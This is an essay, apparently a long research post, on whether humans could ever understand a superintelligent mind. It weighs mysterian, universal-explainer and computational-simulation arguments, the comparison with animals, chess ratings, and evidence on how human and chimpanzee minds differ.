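| Shape with sides of length 1 | Corners | Longest diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | √2, about 1.41 |
| Cube | 8 | √3, about 1.73 |
| Four-dimensional cube | 16 | √4, exactly 2 |

Vlerick and Boudry give the examples of infinity and quantum superposition, in which a particle can be in two places at once. Physicists can describe the behaviour of such particles accurately without any feeling for how it is possible. Conversely, astronomers for centuries had an excellent grasp of a false theory that put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

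Whether people understand Newton's theory of gravity depends on what "understand" means. As Chomsky tells it, Galileo and his successors thought they understood a thing only if a craftsman could in principle build it from parts that push on each other. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, and Newton himself called that "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. Chomsky concludes that physicists then gave up hope of an intelligible world and settled for intelligible theories about it. Vlerick and Boudry would call the same episode a success, since physicists had a true or nearly true theory that defied common sense. Both sides accept that Newton's followers could predict where the planets would be. That kind of understanding is enough for someone who wants to predict what a superintelligence will bring about, but following its reasons may require more.

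The distinction defeats McGinn's argument, but it does not prove that every truth is within human reach, as Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge in a footnote. Students reach the idea of a fourth dimension by adding one number to a list of three, but not every idea can necessarily be reached this way from ideas people already have. In a summary of the paper, Boudry notes that the mysterians consider it hubris to deny that mysteries beyond human reach exist, a charge people can avoid by leaving the question open.

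There may also be many ideas that people could define but could not use. Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, observes that human languages tend to have perhaps 30,000 common words, each of which compresses many details into one concept. A bigger brain might have room for far more. Suppose that one of its words took a thousand pages of English to define. Humans would not be closed to that concept in McGinn's sense, and a team of people might be able to check a single use of it in a month. But they could not keep up with a conversation in which such a word came up in every sentence. This claim is more modest than strict closure and seems likelier to be true, since it requires only more of something that people already have.

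### What people would observe

Nobody can give an example of an idea that humans cannot think, because giving it would show that somebody had thought it. The claim might still have consequences that people can observe. A rat in a maze where the location of food depends on prime numbers suggests two things to look for. The food seems to the rat to turn up at random on one side or the other, and a person who knows about primes finds it every time.

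Wolpert suggests that a stronger mind might make sense of some of what physicists now call random or arbitrary, such as the values of the constants of nature. That is possible, but truly random events would look the same, so apparent randomness is no evidence either way until somebody predicts it. If a machine repeatedly announced in advance exactly when single radioactive atoms would decay, and no physicist could work out how, this would be very strong evidence that physicists had missed something. It would not show that they were *unable* to understand it, because Yudkowsky's 11th-century people could not have explained the air conditioner either, and their brains were as good as modern ones.

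Unexplained success by another mind is weak evidence by itself that some ideas lie beyond human thought. The other mind may have data that people lack, may have searched for longer, or may be keeping its method secret. People would have to rule out these explanations before treating a strange proof from an AI system as a glimpse of an unthinkable idea. A failure to teach would be better evidence. Suppose a machine tried for years to teach people one of its ideas, with any notation and instruments they liked. Its students mastered other ideas that took just as long to explain, but they could never apply this one to a new case, while other machines learned it at once. After enough attempts, it would be reasonable to suspect that humans cannot grasp the idea, though a better teacher might still succeed. Some European mathematicians in the 18th century rejected negative numbers as absurd, and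 schoolchildren now use them.

Chomsky hopes to find the limits of human thought by identifying its innate components and then working out what they exclude. Moro, the linguist who discusses the maze with him, has done experiments on "impossible languages", which break the rules the brain relies on for real ones. But linguists invented those languages and can write down their grammar. Someone who can describe what lies outside a limit has found a limit on one mental faculty and used another to get past it.

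Wolpert ends by proposing that people ask future humans with altered genes, or artificial minds, whether there are ideas that present-day humans cannot conceive. He expects such successors within 50 to 100 years, and they may know the answer. People would have only their word for it, but could check it to some extent. A woman blind from birth can find out that colour is real by giving the same box of socks to two sighted people in separate rooms and asking each to sort them by colour. If the two sets of piles match every time, she knows that the sorting depends on something real about the socks. People could test two superintelligences in the same way, by asking both to sort the same cases using an idea that no human can learn. They would have to make sure that the machines had not agreed on their answers beforehand, and two copies of one program would not count as independent.

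## The argument that humans can understand any mind

Wolpert wants to ask superintelligences about ideas beyond human reach, but some writers think there are no such ideas to ask about. They have different reasons for this optimism, and the reasons support different conclusions:

- Anyone who can follow rules and write on paper can carry out any computation, so if a superintelligence is a computer program, a person can simulate it.
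- People can create and understand any explanation that can be understood at all. Deutsch takes this view, and calls beings with this ability "universal explainers".
- Understanding the general nature of a mind takes only abstract thought and a good knowledge of minds, and people have both. This was Hanson's position in 1998.

### Simulating a mind with pencil and paper

Computational universality is the ability to carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. It requires only simple steps. Turing modelled his idealised machine on a clerk doing calculations, who looks at a symbol, consults a rule, writes something down and moves on. A person with a rule book and unlimited paper can do this. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nobody has proved but nearly all computer scientists accept, such a person can compute anything that any step-by-step method can compute.

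Sullivan used this thesis to argue against the animal comparison. In a message that Hanson quoted in July 1998, he said he could easily believe in a mind that combined those of Einstein, Feynman, Bach, Turing and Darwin. But he found it incoherent to rely on the Church–Turing thesis to argue that a computer could think, and then assume that the result would do something no Turing machine can do. In his comment on Vinge, he compared the gap between people and superintelligences to the gap between an old processor and a new one. He wrote that a real difference in kind would be like the one between any computer and a wristwatch.

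Sullivan is right about any mind that runs on an ordinary computer, but the arithmetic for a real system shows how little this helps. The French company Mistral released the language model Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by doing arithmetic with its parameters, which are numbers it learned in training. According to Mistral (2026), it has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for any one token. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains that the rest are idle because the model contains 128 specialised sub-networks and uses only four of them, plus a shared one, at each step.

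Each active parameter needs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition. For someone who did one operation a second, day and night, a single token would take

52 billion × 2 = 104 billion operations

104 billion seconds ÷ 31.6 million seconds in a year ≈ 3,300 years

(Gerke's *Large 4* gives about 49 billion active parameters for the preview version, which makes it 3,100 years per token.) A reply of 300 tokens would take about a million years. This is an underestimate, because it leaves out arithmetic that grows with the length of the text, and because hardly anyone can multiply two long numbers in a second. Mistral charges $2.10 for a million tokens of output, so a token that would take 3,300 years to work out by hand costs about two ten-thousandths of a cent.

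If all 8 billion people on Earth could share the work perfectly, each would do 13 operations and the token would be ready in 13 seconds. They could not share it perfectly, because each layer of the model needs the results of the one before. They would also make mistakes, and one error in every thousand operations would add up to 104 million errors for a single token.

So a person could in principle simulate the model, but using this method to predict what a superintelligence would do would take until thousands of years after it had acted. A second copy of the program could make the prediction in time, just as a copy of a chess program can predict the original's moves, but then people would have done none of the thinking.

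### Accuracy without understanding

After 3,300 years the person with the pencil would have a list of probabilities for the next token. He might see that "Paris" was the most likely and have no idea why. The philosopher John Searle made the best-known version of this point in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with an English rule book that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to the ones that come in. The man's answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Critics reply that the man and the rule book together understand Chinese. That may be right, but the man still doesn't, and people who want to judge a superintelligence need to understand it themselves.

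A more detailed model of a mind is usually more accurate but harder to understand. For example, Mistral claims, according to news.at, that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. Someone who predicts that it will refuse every such request has a one-sentence model of it and understands that model completely. If Mistral's figure is right, the prediction will be wrong about 3.4% of the time.

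He could do better by studying the exceptions. Perhaps the model helps more often when an attack looks like defensive testing, or when the request is in a rare language. Each exception he adds to his description removes a few errors but makes the description harder to keep in mind. If he went on until no errors were left, he might end up with something like the full list of the model's parameters, which he can't understand.

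People who argue that humans can understand any mind are right that humans can model one in as much detail as they care to work out. But the detail is useful to a person only as long as they can still see what follows from it.

Understanding doesn't require simulation either. The Ackermann function can be defined in three short lines, but its values grow so fast that A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits and the universe is too small to hold A(5, 5) written out. A student can still prove that computing A(5, 5) would eventually end. One LessWrong reader used the same function to make the opposite point. He said he could probably compute A(5, 5) given an infinite notebook and infinite time, but that this would have little to do with understanding the result, which for him means forming opinions about it and fitting it into a picture of the world.

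### Deutsch's universal explainers

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that people arrive at explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and that there is no limit to what they can understand this way. He answers the objection that human brains are too small by arguing that if they lack only speed and memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. He quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

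The objector might instead mean that some other mind could understand things that people could not, however much help they had. Deutsch thinks this amounts to saying that the world is not explicable, and is no better than believing in the supernatural. He concludes that a true AI would also be a universal explainer, and would differ from people only in things like speed and memory.

The comparison with the supernatural is unfair, because someone who thinks that certain ideas are beyond humans can still hold that everything has a natural cause and that some mind could discover it. Wolpert's dog will never know that the white lines in the sky are exhaust trails, but they still have a natural cause. Deutsch can answer that dogs, unlike people, are not explainers at all. Here he assumes that there is only one grade of explainer, which is what his opponents question.

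Explanatory universality also does not follow from computational universality. A phone is a universal computer, apart from its limited memory, but it can't explain anything without the right program. A person can carry out a computation by following rules that someone else supplied, but to explain something he has to think of an idea and recognise that it is a good one. A brain might be able to follow any rules without being able to think of every idea. Deutsch agrees that computing power is not enough, and says that creativity depends on a kind of program that nobody yet knows how to write. That view is reasonable, but it means he is claiming that this program has no limits before anyone has seen it.

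Turing could prove that his machine was universal because he had first defined computation exactly. Nobody has defined explanation or learning in general as precisely, so there is no theorem that people are universal explainers or "universal learners". Mathematicians do have exact definitions for some tasks, such as predicting sequences, but no predictor is universal, since every predictor fails on some sequence that another program gets right. This doesn't refute Deutsch, who denies that explaining is the same as predicting, but his claim lacks the certainty of Turing's proof.

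Neuroscience offers some support for a weaker claim. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* proposes that the brain learns all its significant mental algorithms. Only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits would be innate. The hypothesis goes back to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has much the same simple structure throughout. If this is right, the same tissue can learn to see, to speak or to do algebra. But such a brain may still be unable to learn some things, because its innate learning machinery could limit it. Other mammals also have a fairly uniform cortex, and they do not learn algebra.

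A LessWrong reader objected to Deutsch's use of Einstein's pencil. He argued that the pencil helps because the important results go back into Einstein's head, where Einstein can reason further with them. He then imagined teaching his kindergarten self the symbol manipulations that connect an abstract branch of algebra with the physics of semiconductors. The child could carry out every step but would not know what any of it was for. If he forgot a step, he could not work it out again and might not notice that it was missing.

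A good test of understanding is whether someone can restore a missing step. The man simulating Mistral's model would fail it, because he could not reconstruct a missing page of parameters. The same reader conceded that he might come to understand anything if engineers extended his brain gradually enough for the additions to become part of his mind. But the person who then understood a superintelligence would be an enhanced future human, who might be unable to explain it to anyone alive today.

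### Ants, chimpanzees and the 2022 debate

DragonGod defended a view close to Deutsch's on LessWrong in 2022, and the replies included some of the best objections to it. DragonGod suspected that the typical human is closer in kind to the best mind physics allows than to a honeybee. On this account, brains became universal learners somewhere between bees and humans. No learner can be more than universal, so no further leap is possible, and a superintelligence would only be faster, with a larger memory and a longer attention span.

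One common reply is that an ant's nervous system might be a universal computer too. The building blocks of computation are so simple that a network of a few hundred thousand neurons could probably run any program, given the right wiring and enough external memory. Yet nobody concludes that ants can understand humans. DragonGod accepted that an ant's nervous system might be universal, but answered that nobody can teach an ant to use it that way, whereas people invented the idea of a universal computer and can learn how one works.

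This answer accounts for the ant, but it gives up the mathematical part of the argument. If universal hardware is not enough, understanding depends on what a creature can learn, and no theorem covers that.

Another reader asked which part of DragonGod's argument a chimpanzee could not have made when comparing itself with an ant, shortly before humans took over the world. DragonGod replied that a chimpanzee cannot learn what computation is. This difference is real, but only people can notice it. A chimpanzee able to consider the question would have compared itself with ants and found nothing missing from its own mind. People would likewise find nothing missing from their own minds whether or not anything was.

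A harder question for DragonGod was which humans are universal learners. One commenter asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 is one, then someone with 80, then 90. If universality is all or nothing, and some people lack it, there must be a point at which ten more IQ points make someone able to learn everything. If it is a matter of degree, some possible mind could have more of it than the smartest human. Another commenter said he knew people of normal mental health who would never understand decimal points, however long they lived and studied.

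DragonGod could say that everybody has the ability and some people are merely slow, but it is hard to see what evidence would count against that claim. A better defence is to separate following rules from learning ideas. Almost anyone who can read can follow simple written rules, and that is enough for computational universality, which is all or nothing apart from limits on time and paper. The ability to learn ideas varies a great deal from person to person, and the commenter's question shows why it is risky to assume that humans have it to the greatest possible degree.

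The same commenter offered a thought experiment. A person lives forever in a simulated world with unlimited resources and every book ever written, and has to find a way out that a superintelligence would spot quickly. He can bring in any number of helpers, but none smarter than himself. If people are universal learners, anyone should succeed eventually. One respondent said he didn't think he could, and proposed raising generations of descendants until chance mutations produced someone clever enough. This plan might work, but it relies on getting a better brain, which a universal learner should not need. The thought experiment proves little, since it relies only on readers' feelings about whether they could escape.

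### Knowing what kind of mind it is

Hanson's argument concerns only the general nature of a mind, so it doesn't depend on simulation or universal explainers. In a passage that the writer Magnus Vinding quotes with approval in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Hanson says that one mind's grasp of another's general nature seems to depend mainly on whether it can understand abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem to have no abstract understanding of anything. People can understand abstractly, and computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour give them ways to describe minds unlike their own.

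Hanson also argued on the Extropians list that people can already imagine many kinds of mind that nobody has built. For his opponents to be right that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible, the world would have to start producing creatures that people cannot imagine before it got very far with the ones they can, and the unimaginable ones would have to be those that mattered. He noted that older researchers complain that each generation reinvents the same concepts of mind under new names. This could mean that the main concepts have already been found or, if his opponents are right, that people cannot find the important ones.

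Hanson weakened his case when he added that even some "really stupid" computer systems could understand almost anything that people explained to them in enough detail. Computers in 1998 could execute almost anything that people described in enough detail, but they didn't need to understand it, just as a pocket calculator doesn't need to understand arithmetic and the man in Searle's Chinese room doesn't need to understand Chinese.

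He also allowed that people might need new concepts to understand the most capable new minds. He saw little reason to think these concepts would be impossible to explain, and pointed out how much researchers had learned about quantum computers within a few years of serious study. This is encouraging about what people can eventually learn. But researchers had those years because quantum computers were not doing anything in the meantime, whereas a superintelligence might act while people were still trying to understand it.

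Ramez Naam, a software engineer and author whom Vinding quotes at length, goes further than Hanson. He says that the laws of physics will still govern any future technology and that people can describe it with economics, game theory, evolutionary theory and information theory. His extreme example is a "Matrioshka Brain", a computer that surrounds a star and runs on its light. He says he could calculate how much computing it could do over the star's lifetime.

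A rough version of the calculation is easy. Erasing one bit of information costs at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, so

3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits erased per second

A colder machine, or one that erased less information, could compute more with the same energy. Naam adds that the speed of light limits how closely several such brains could work together. The star nearest the sun is about 4.2 light years away, so a brain here would wait more than eight years for an answer from there.

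These are real facts about a mind that would be far more capable than any person, and no chimpanzee knows anything comparable about people. But the figure of 10⁴⁷ would be the same whether the machine was playing chess against itself, composing music or planning to take over another star. Similarly, someone who knows a company's budget knows that the company cannot spend more than that for long, but not what it will make.

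Economics and game theory come closer to describing behaviour, but they need assumptions about who the agents are and what they want. Naam expects patterns of information inside the machine to compete for its finite resources, and parasites and symbiotic partners to evolve as they do among living things. This is plausible if the machine contains many independent programs that copy themselves with errors. If it is one agent that makes exact copies and checks them, there may be no such competition. Vinding concludes from what is known of economic growth that a single AI is unlikely to pull suddenly ahead of the rest of the world. This conclusion depends on whether growth driven by human workers is a good guide to growth driven by machines, which economics alone cannot settle.

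People can also know the laws of nature without knowing what follows from them. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Nielsen gave the example of quantum cloning. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen found this encouraging, because it suggests that people can discover many more limits on future technology without new physics. But it also means that physicists overlooked a simple consequence of their own theory for about half a century. A superintelligence could start from the same physics as people and know of many possibilities that they had missed.

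Hanson is therefore right that a person can know what kind of mind a superintelligence is without being its equal. How useful this is depends on how specific the knowledge is. A superintelligence certainly runs on a computer and must obey physics, but knowing this gives little idea of what to expect from it. Knowing that it wants to win chess games would be very informative, but no general science of mind will reveal that about a particular machine.

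### Paper, computers and other people

All these arguments assume that people will have help, and people have already had a great deal of it. Vinding stresses that the human brain achieves little on its own. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as people do now, but they had nobody to teach them. Books and hard disks store far more than a brain can, and more reliably.

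Writing helps most with problems that a person can solve in pieces. An accountant checking a long sum needs to keep only one column in mind at a time, because the rest is written down. Writing helps less when a person has to see how many facts all fit together, because she can think only about the notes she has just reread. A detective may have every fact of a case on file and still miss the solution because the two facts that matter are in different folders and he never thinks of them at the same moment.

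Computers remove much of the drudgery and nearly all of the mistakes. One of the replies to DragonGod mentioned the effect of cutting an error rate from 5% to 0.000001%. If one mistake ruins a plan, and each step independently has a 5% chance of a mistake, a plan of 100 steps succeeds with probability

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about six times in a thousand. At the lower rate, a plan of a *million* steps succeeds 99% of the time. The difference is only one of degree, but someone with the higher error rate could not carry out the longer plan at all. People can get the lower rate too by handing the steps to a computer, as long as they can say exactly what each step is.

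Hanson placed most weight on cooperation. In his comment on Vinge, he wrote that individuals may be limited in how much complexity they can handle but humanity as a whole is not, and that groups already understand things that none of their members do. A large hospital is one example, and Sullivan's Boeing 747 is another. But people in a group have to talk to each other, and a group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. Organisations cope by dividing the work so that most pairs never need to speak, which works as long as the important connections lie within departments rather than between them.

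One commenter listed the subjects he knew something about, such as programming and linear algebra, and many more he knew almost nothing about, such as chemistry, law and rocket science. Other people could cover nearly all the gaps, but he pointed out that an AI could be good at everything at once and combine fields in ways that separate experts could not. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 fields, and someone who has mastered two fields can see for himself how only one of those pairs fits together.

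A superintelligence could use the same aids, so they help people understand more without necessarily narrowing the gap. Even with these aids, no single person may understand the whole of a machine's plan. A group of a thousand specialists might be said to understand it when each member understands only a thousandth of it. A politician who has to decide whether to allow the plan still needs someone to tell her in a few pages what it would do.

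### Whether every fact has a short explanation

The politician will get her few pages only if a short explanation exists, and mathematics does not guarantee that one does. There are 2ⁿ different strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than 10 bits shorter than n bits. So fewer than one string in 1,024 has a description that saves more than 10 bits, and the rest, like the record of coin tosses, can hardly be shortened.

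Someone who agrees with Deutsch can fairly reply that the world is not a random string. Newton's laws fit on a page and describe the motion of countless falling apples and orbiting moons. People have found short explanations in one science after another. But this may be partly because short explanations are the ones people can find, so their success is weak evidence of how many facts have only long explanations.

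Some short mathematical statements can be proved, but only with very long proofs. Suppose a computer could use the length of any provable statement to calculate a limit on the length of its shortest proof. It could then decide whether any statement was provable by checking every possible proof up to that limit. Logicians have shown that no program can decide this for a system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. So for any rule a computer could use to calculate the limit, each such system has provable statements whose shortest proofs are far longer than the rule allows. A superintelligence using the same axioms would face the same long proofs, but it could read much more of them than a person could.

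The four-colour theorem may be a mild example. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. A child can understand the statement. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. Later mathematicians reduced the number of cases, but nobody has found a proof that a person could comfortably check by hand, or knows whether one exists. People know that the theorem is true and can use it to colour maps, but many still want an explanation of why it is true.

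## What the comparison with animals shows and does not show

People on both sides of the dispute have appealed to ants, dogs and chimpanzees, usually in a sentence or two and without saying why the comparison should hold. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Intelligence lies on one scale, with humans far above ants.
2. A mind could stand as far above humans as humans stand above ants.
3. A gap of that size has the same effect on understanding wherever on the scale it falls.
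4. Ants understand nothing about humans.
5. So humans would understand nothing about such a mind.

The first three lines are premises that people who use the comparison seldom state. The fourth is close to the truth for an ant, since nothing in an ant represents a person, but it would be false for a dog, which can tell when its owner is about to leave. The gap between humans and other animals varies greatly with the animal, though writers often switch between animals as if it made no difference. A human has about 86 billion neurons, some 340,000 times as many as an ant's 250,000, whereas a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

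### Many kinds of thinking

In a 2017 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly denies that intelligence forms a ladder. He says there is no scientific evidence for ranking animals as different as a blue whale, a parrot and an octopus. In his view, each animal has its own mix of abilities, such as a squirrel's memory, over years, of where it buried several thousand acorns. He may be overstating squirrel memory, since squirrels also find buried nuts by smell, but desert ants would illustrate the point just as well. They can wander for a kilometre across a bare salt pan and then walk straight home, which few people could do. Kelly expects machines to be equally uneven. He notes that two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class outdo people physically, but no single machine beats the average person at everything.

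The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the case more carefully. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much each should count towards a total. Some made-up scores for two abilities show why this matters:

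| | Arithmetic | Reading faces | Total if both count equally | Total if faces count for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Machine A | 100 | 2 | 51 | 6.9 |
| Machine B | 100 | 20 | 60 | 24 |

Machine A scores higher than the person under one weighting and lower under the other, and no fact about the machine determines which weighting is right. Machine B is better at both tasks, so it scores higher under any weighting. A superintelligence would likewise be better than humans at nearly every kind of thinking, so one could exist even if there is no single scale of intelligence. But machine B's lead over the person shrinks from 50 points to 14 when the weights change. The comparison with ants depends on the size of the lead, because it is about a mind "as far" above humans as humans are above ants, and that phrase has no definite meaning without agreed weights.

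Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that anything like machine B will appear. They expect "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with errors that few humans would make, sometimes within a single field. Programs that label images, for instance, can make bad mistakes when a picture is changed in ways people cannot see. Experiments suggest that such a program is responding consistently to features that people cannot detect. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack intelligence.

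Their forecast is less secure than their argument about scales. They think people will probably keep some advantages for as long as machines and brains differ in architecture. But a different architecture only makes it likely that a machine's weaknesses will differ from ours, and even its weakest abilities could still reach or exceed the human level.

The animal comparison also leaves out the danger that a machine could be hard to understand because its intelligence is strange, even if it is no more intelligent than the people studying it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that octopuses are less familiar to people than dogs are, and that people find it hard even to understand an octopus's goals. People don't usually attribute this difficulty to octopuses being more intelligent than dogs, let alone people.

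### How much room there is above humans

Kelly also questions the second premise. He argues that every physical quantity has a limit, so intelligence presumably has one too, and it might be at or only slightly above the human level. But a limit can be far above human ability. The speed of light, the limit on speed, is about 24 million times the fastest sprinter's top speed.

Human evolution gives some reason to think that humans are nearer the bottom than the top of the relevant range of intelligence. People 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, and they built civilisations soon afterwards on an evolutionary timescale. Slightly less able relatives of humans had lived for millions of years without building any. Humans may therefore have about the minimum intelligence a species needs for civilisation.

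The timing doesn't fit this perfectly, because *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and farming only about 12,000. If human brains were capable of farming long before it began, people may have been held back by an unstable climate or a small population rather than by a need for slightly more intelligence. Still, nothing in this history suggests that humans are close to an upper limit on intelligence. The human brain has to run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, and neither limit applies to machines.

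Vinding uses chess to argue that the human range of ability is wider than people think. He disputes a scale on which a rat scores 30 for intelligence, a chimpanzee 60, the average human 98 and Einstein 100, with future AI systems many hundreds of points higher. In chess, a beginner has an Elo rating of around 300, the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and Vinding cites an estimate that perfect play would rate about 3600. The gap between the beginner and Carlsen is then 2,582 points, more than three times the gap of about 718 between Carlsen and perfect play. He adds that computers needed more than four decades, and a millionfold increase in computing power, to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion.

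These figures date from 2020. The strongest chess programs now rate above 3600 on lists based on their games against one another, so either the estimate for perfect play was too low or the lists do not match the human scale. Top programs hardly ever play rated games against people, so it is hard to tell which. The correction makes little difference to Vinding's comparison, because perfect play would have to rate above 5,464 before the champion was further from it than from the beginner.

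A gap in chess ratings does not directly measure a gap in intelligence. Carlsen was once a beginner with the same brain, so much of the distance from 300 to 2882 comes from training. Ratings also have a ceiling that depends on the game. A bright child can reach it at noughts and crosses, and two chess players who never lose will draw all their games and end up with equal ratings, even if one can see much further ahead. Humans can get fairly close to the limit in chess, which has fixed rules, but nobody knows of a similar limit for scientific research or running a company.

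Even "fairly close" is less reassuring than it sounds. At 718 points behind, the champion would score about one point in 63 games.

So the second premise is plausible as a claim about what is possible, and neither Kelly nor Vinding gives a strong reason to reject it.

### Steps that happen only once

The third premise is the weakest. An ant understands a dog no better than it understands a human, although almost anyone would rank the dog closer to the ant in intelligence. The ant fails because of what it lacks, and the size of the gap has little to do with it.

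Vinding makes a similar point about chimpanzees. He thinks two things separate modern humans from them: symbolic language, with which people can describe things they have never seen, and cumulative technology, in which each generation improves on the inventions of the last. He calls each a step from zero to one and argues that nobody can repeat it. Humans went from having no physics to predicting the positions of the planets, and a superintelligence could only make those predictions slightly more accurate. Biologists could discover natural selection only once. Humans also went from living on the energy in their food to harvesting hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, and harvesting more would be a difference of quantity.

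This is right about the achievements on his list, but the planets are a favourable example for his argument. Nobody has a working theory of how the brain produces consciousness, so a superintelligence might still go from almost no explanation to a complete one. A step that happens only once can also be followed by other such steps. People invented the wheel once, and several thousand years later other people went from having no aircraft to having some.

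Vinding therefore cannot rule out a further step as important as language. People who had not taken that step might not notice that anything was missing. But nobody can say what the step would be, so the fact that it is possible is a weak reason to expect it.

### What separates humans from chimpanzees

How far the comparison with animals applies depends partly on whether humans came to think differently from other animals through a change in the brain or a change in culture. If a change in the brain gave humans a new way of thinking, a different kind of machine might have another that human brains cannot support. But if the difference came mostly from language and teaching, humans might be able to understand the next advance with the same brains they used to learn physics.

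*Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) argues that the difference between human and animal minds lies in the brain. They claim that many animals can learn relations they perceive, such as one object being like another, but only humans reason systematically about relations between relations. For example, a preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although the two pairs look nothing alike.

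Several animals seem to pass tests of this ability. In one, an animal that sees a matching pair, AA, has to choose another matching pair, BB, over a mixed one, CD. Penn and colleagues reply that the animal may only be judging how much variety each picture contains. They cite an experiment in which two baboons and two humans learned the task with arrays of 16 icons, either all the same or all different. When the sample had only two icons, the humans did about as well as before. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons matched, but fell to chance when they differed.

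A standard measure of variety, Shannon entropy, explains the pattern. For equally common icons it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different ones:

| Sample | Variety |
|---|---|
| 16 icons, all different | log₂ 16 = 4 bits |
| 2 icons, both different | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Any number of identical icons | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

With two icons, a "different" display is only one bit away from a "same" display instead of four, so an animal judging variety would start to confuse the two displays.

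Penn and colleagues accept that language helps people reason but deny that it explains the gap between human and animal minds. In their view, decades of teaching symbols to apes, dolphins and parrots have not made the trained animals any better than untrained ones at reasoning about analogies or hidden causes. They also describe a man with brain damage who could no longer produce or understand sentences but still looked after his family's finances and passed tests of reasoning about causes and about other people's beliefs.

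The case of the man with brain damage is less decisive than it looks, because he had language for most of his life before losing it, and it may have permanently shaped his brain. Penn and colleagues acknowledge this, but ask why language would reshape only human brains in this way. In *Taking symbols for granted?*, Lupyan (2008) agrees that animals cannot do this kind of reasoning as humans do, but suspects that humans owe much of it to the symbols that language, culture and schooling supply. He points out that adults, too, often miss analogies when surface similarities mislead them.

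Other replies to Penn and colleagues dispute how large the gap is. Louis Herman and two co-authors describe a dolphin, Akeakamai, that had learned to follow three-gesture instructions. She understood combinations of four and five gestures the first time she saw them. Michael Siegal and Rosemary Varley object that Penn's group seem to credit reasoning only to creatures that can explain it in words, which no animal could do however well it reasoned.

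Later work on chimpanzees also narrows the gap. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, hid treats in boxes at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda and gave the animals clues of different strength. A weak clue might be the sound of a treat in a shaken box, and a strong one a direct view of it, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*. The researchers report that the chimpanzees kept their first belief when the evidence against it was weaker and gave it up when that evidence was stronger. They infer that the animals represent pieces of evidence explicitly and weigh them against each other.

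A conference abstract from the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, ESPP (2026), describes four studies along these lines, the first two with 15 chimpanzees. The studies also examined whether chimpanzees respond to second-order evidence, which is evidence about how good other evidence is. If they do, they can grasp something close to a relation between relations, at least when food is at stake. Chimpanzees have not developed physics, but this ability would still be more than the zero from which Vinding's first step begins.

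Vinding's second step also needs correcting. Morgan and Feldman (2024) conclude in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* that animal cultures accumulate changes too. Humpback whale songs, for example, spread between groups and become more complex over time (ASU News, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024). According to SciTechDaily, Morgan thinks that animal cultures run into constraints and stop developing, whereas human culture "just keeps going". Whale song is not technology, so Vinding could keep a narrower version of his claim. The correction may even help him, because a culture with no built-in stopping point might eventually catch up with ideas that are now too hard, although it could also keep developing forever without reaching all of them.

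The strongest objection to the idea of a single step comes from Suddendorf (2008), who argues in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* that humans look so different from other animals because all their closest relatives have died out. Some 40,000 years ago, humans shared the planet with Neanderthals and with *Homo floresiensis*, a small species from Indonesia, and the mental gap between humans and their nearest neighbours was much narrower. Penn and colleagues agree that if every creature that ever lived were still alive, there would be almost no gap. The step from zero to one was then a gradual change, in which small differences added up to what now looks like a difference in kind, and the same could happen again above the human level.

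### Speed, memory and gunpowder

Large differences of degree can also act like differences in kind during a contest. Examples include speed and an error rate low enough for plans of a million steps. Suppose two companies compete in a market where conditions change every hour, and one needs a week to understand any move its rival makes. By the time its analysts understand the first move, the rival may have made more than 160 others. The analysts could eventually understand every move, but that would not help them compete.

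A gap in knowledge alone can have a similar effect, as in Yudkowsky's example of the air conditioner. A medieval lord who watched someone mix saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal could not have understood what the other man was doing, even if the lord was more intelligent. But he would have known if gunpowder had brought down his wall, and he could have learned the recipe in an afternoon. Within a few generations, European builders had replaced tall castle walls with low, thick ones that stood up better to cannon.

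No amount of teaching would do the same for an ant. The lord's case shows that a person can be as lost as an ant for a time without having an ant's permanent limits. His ability to learn would not have protected him if he was standing behind the wall when it fell.

### Ants did not build humans

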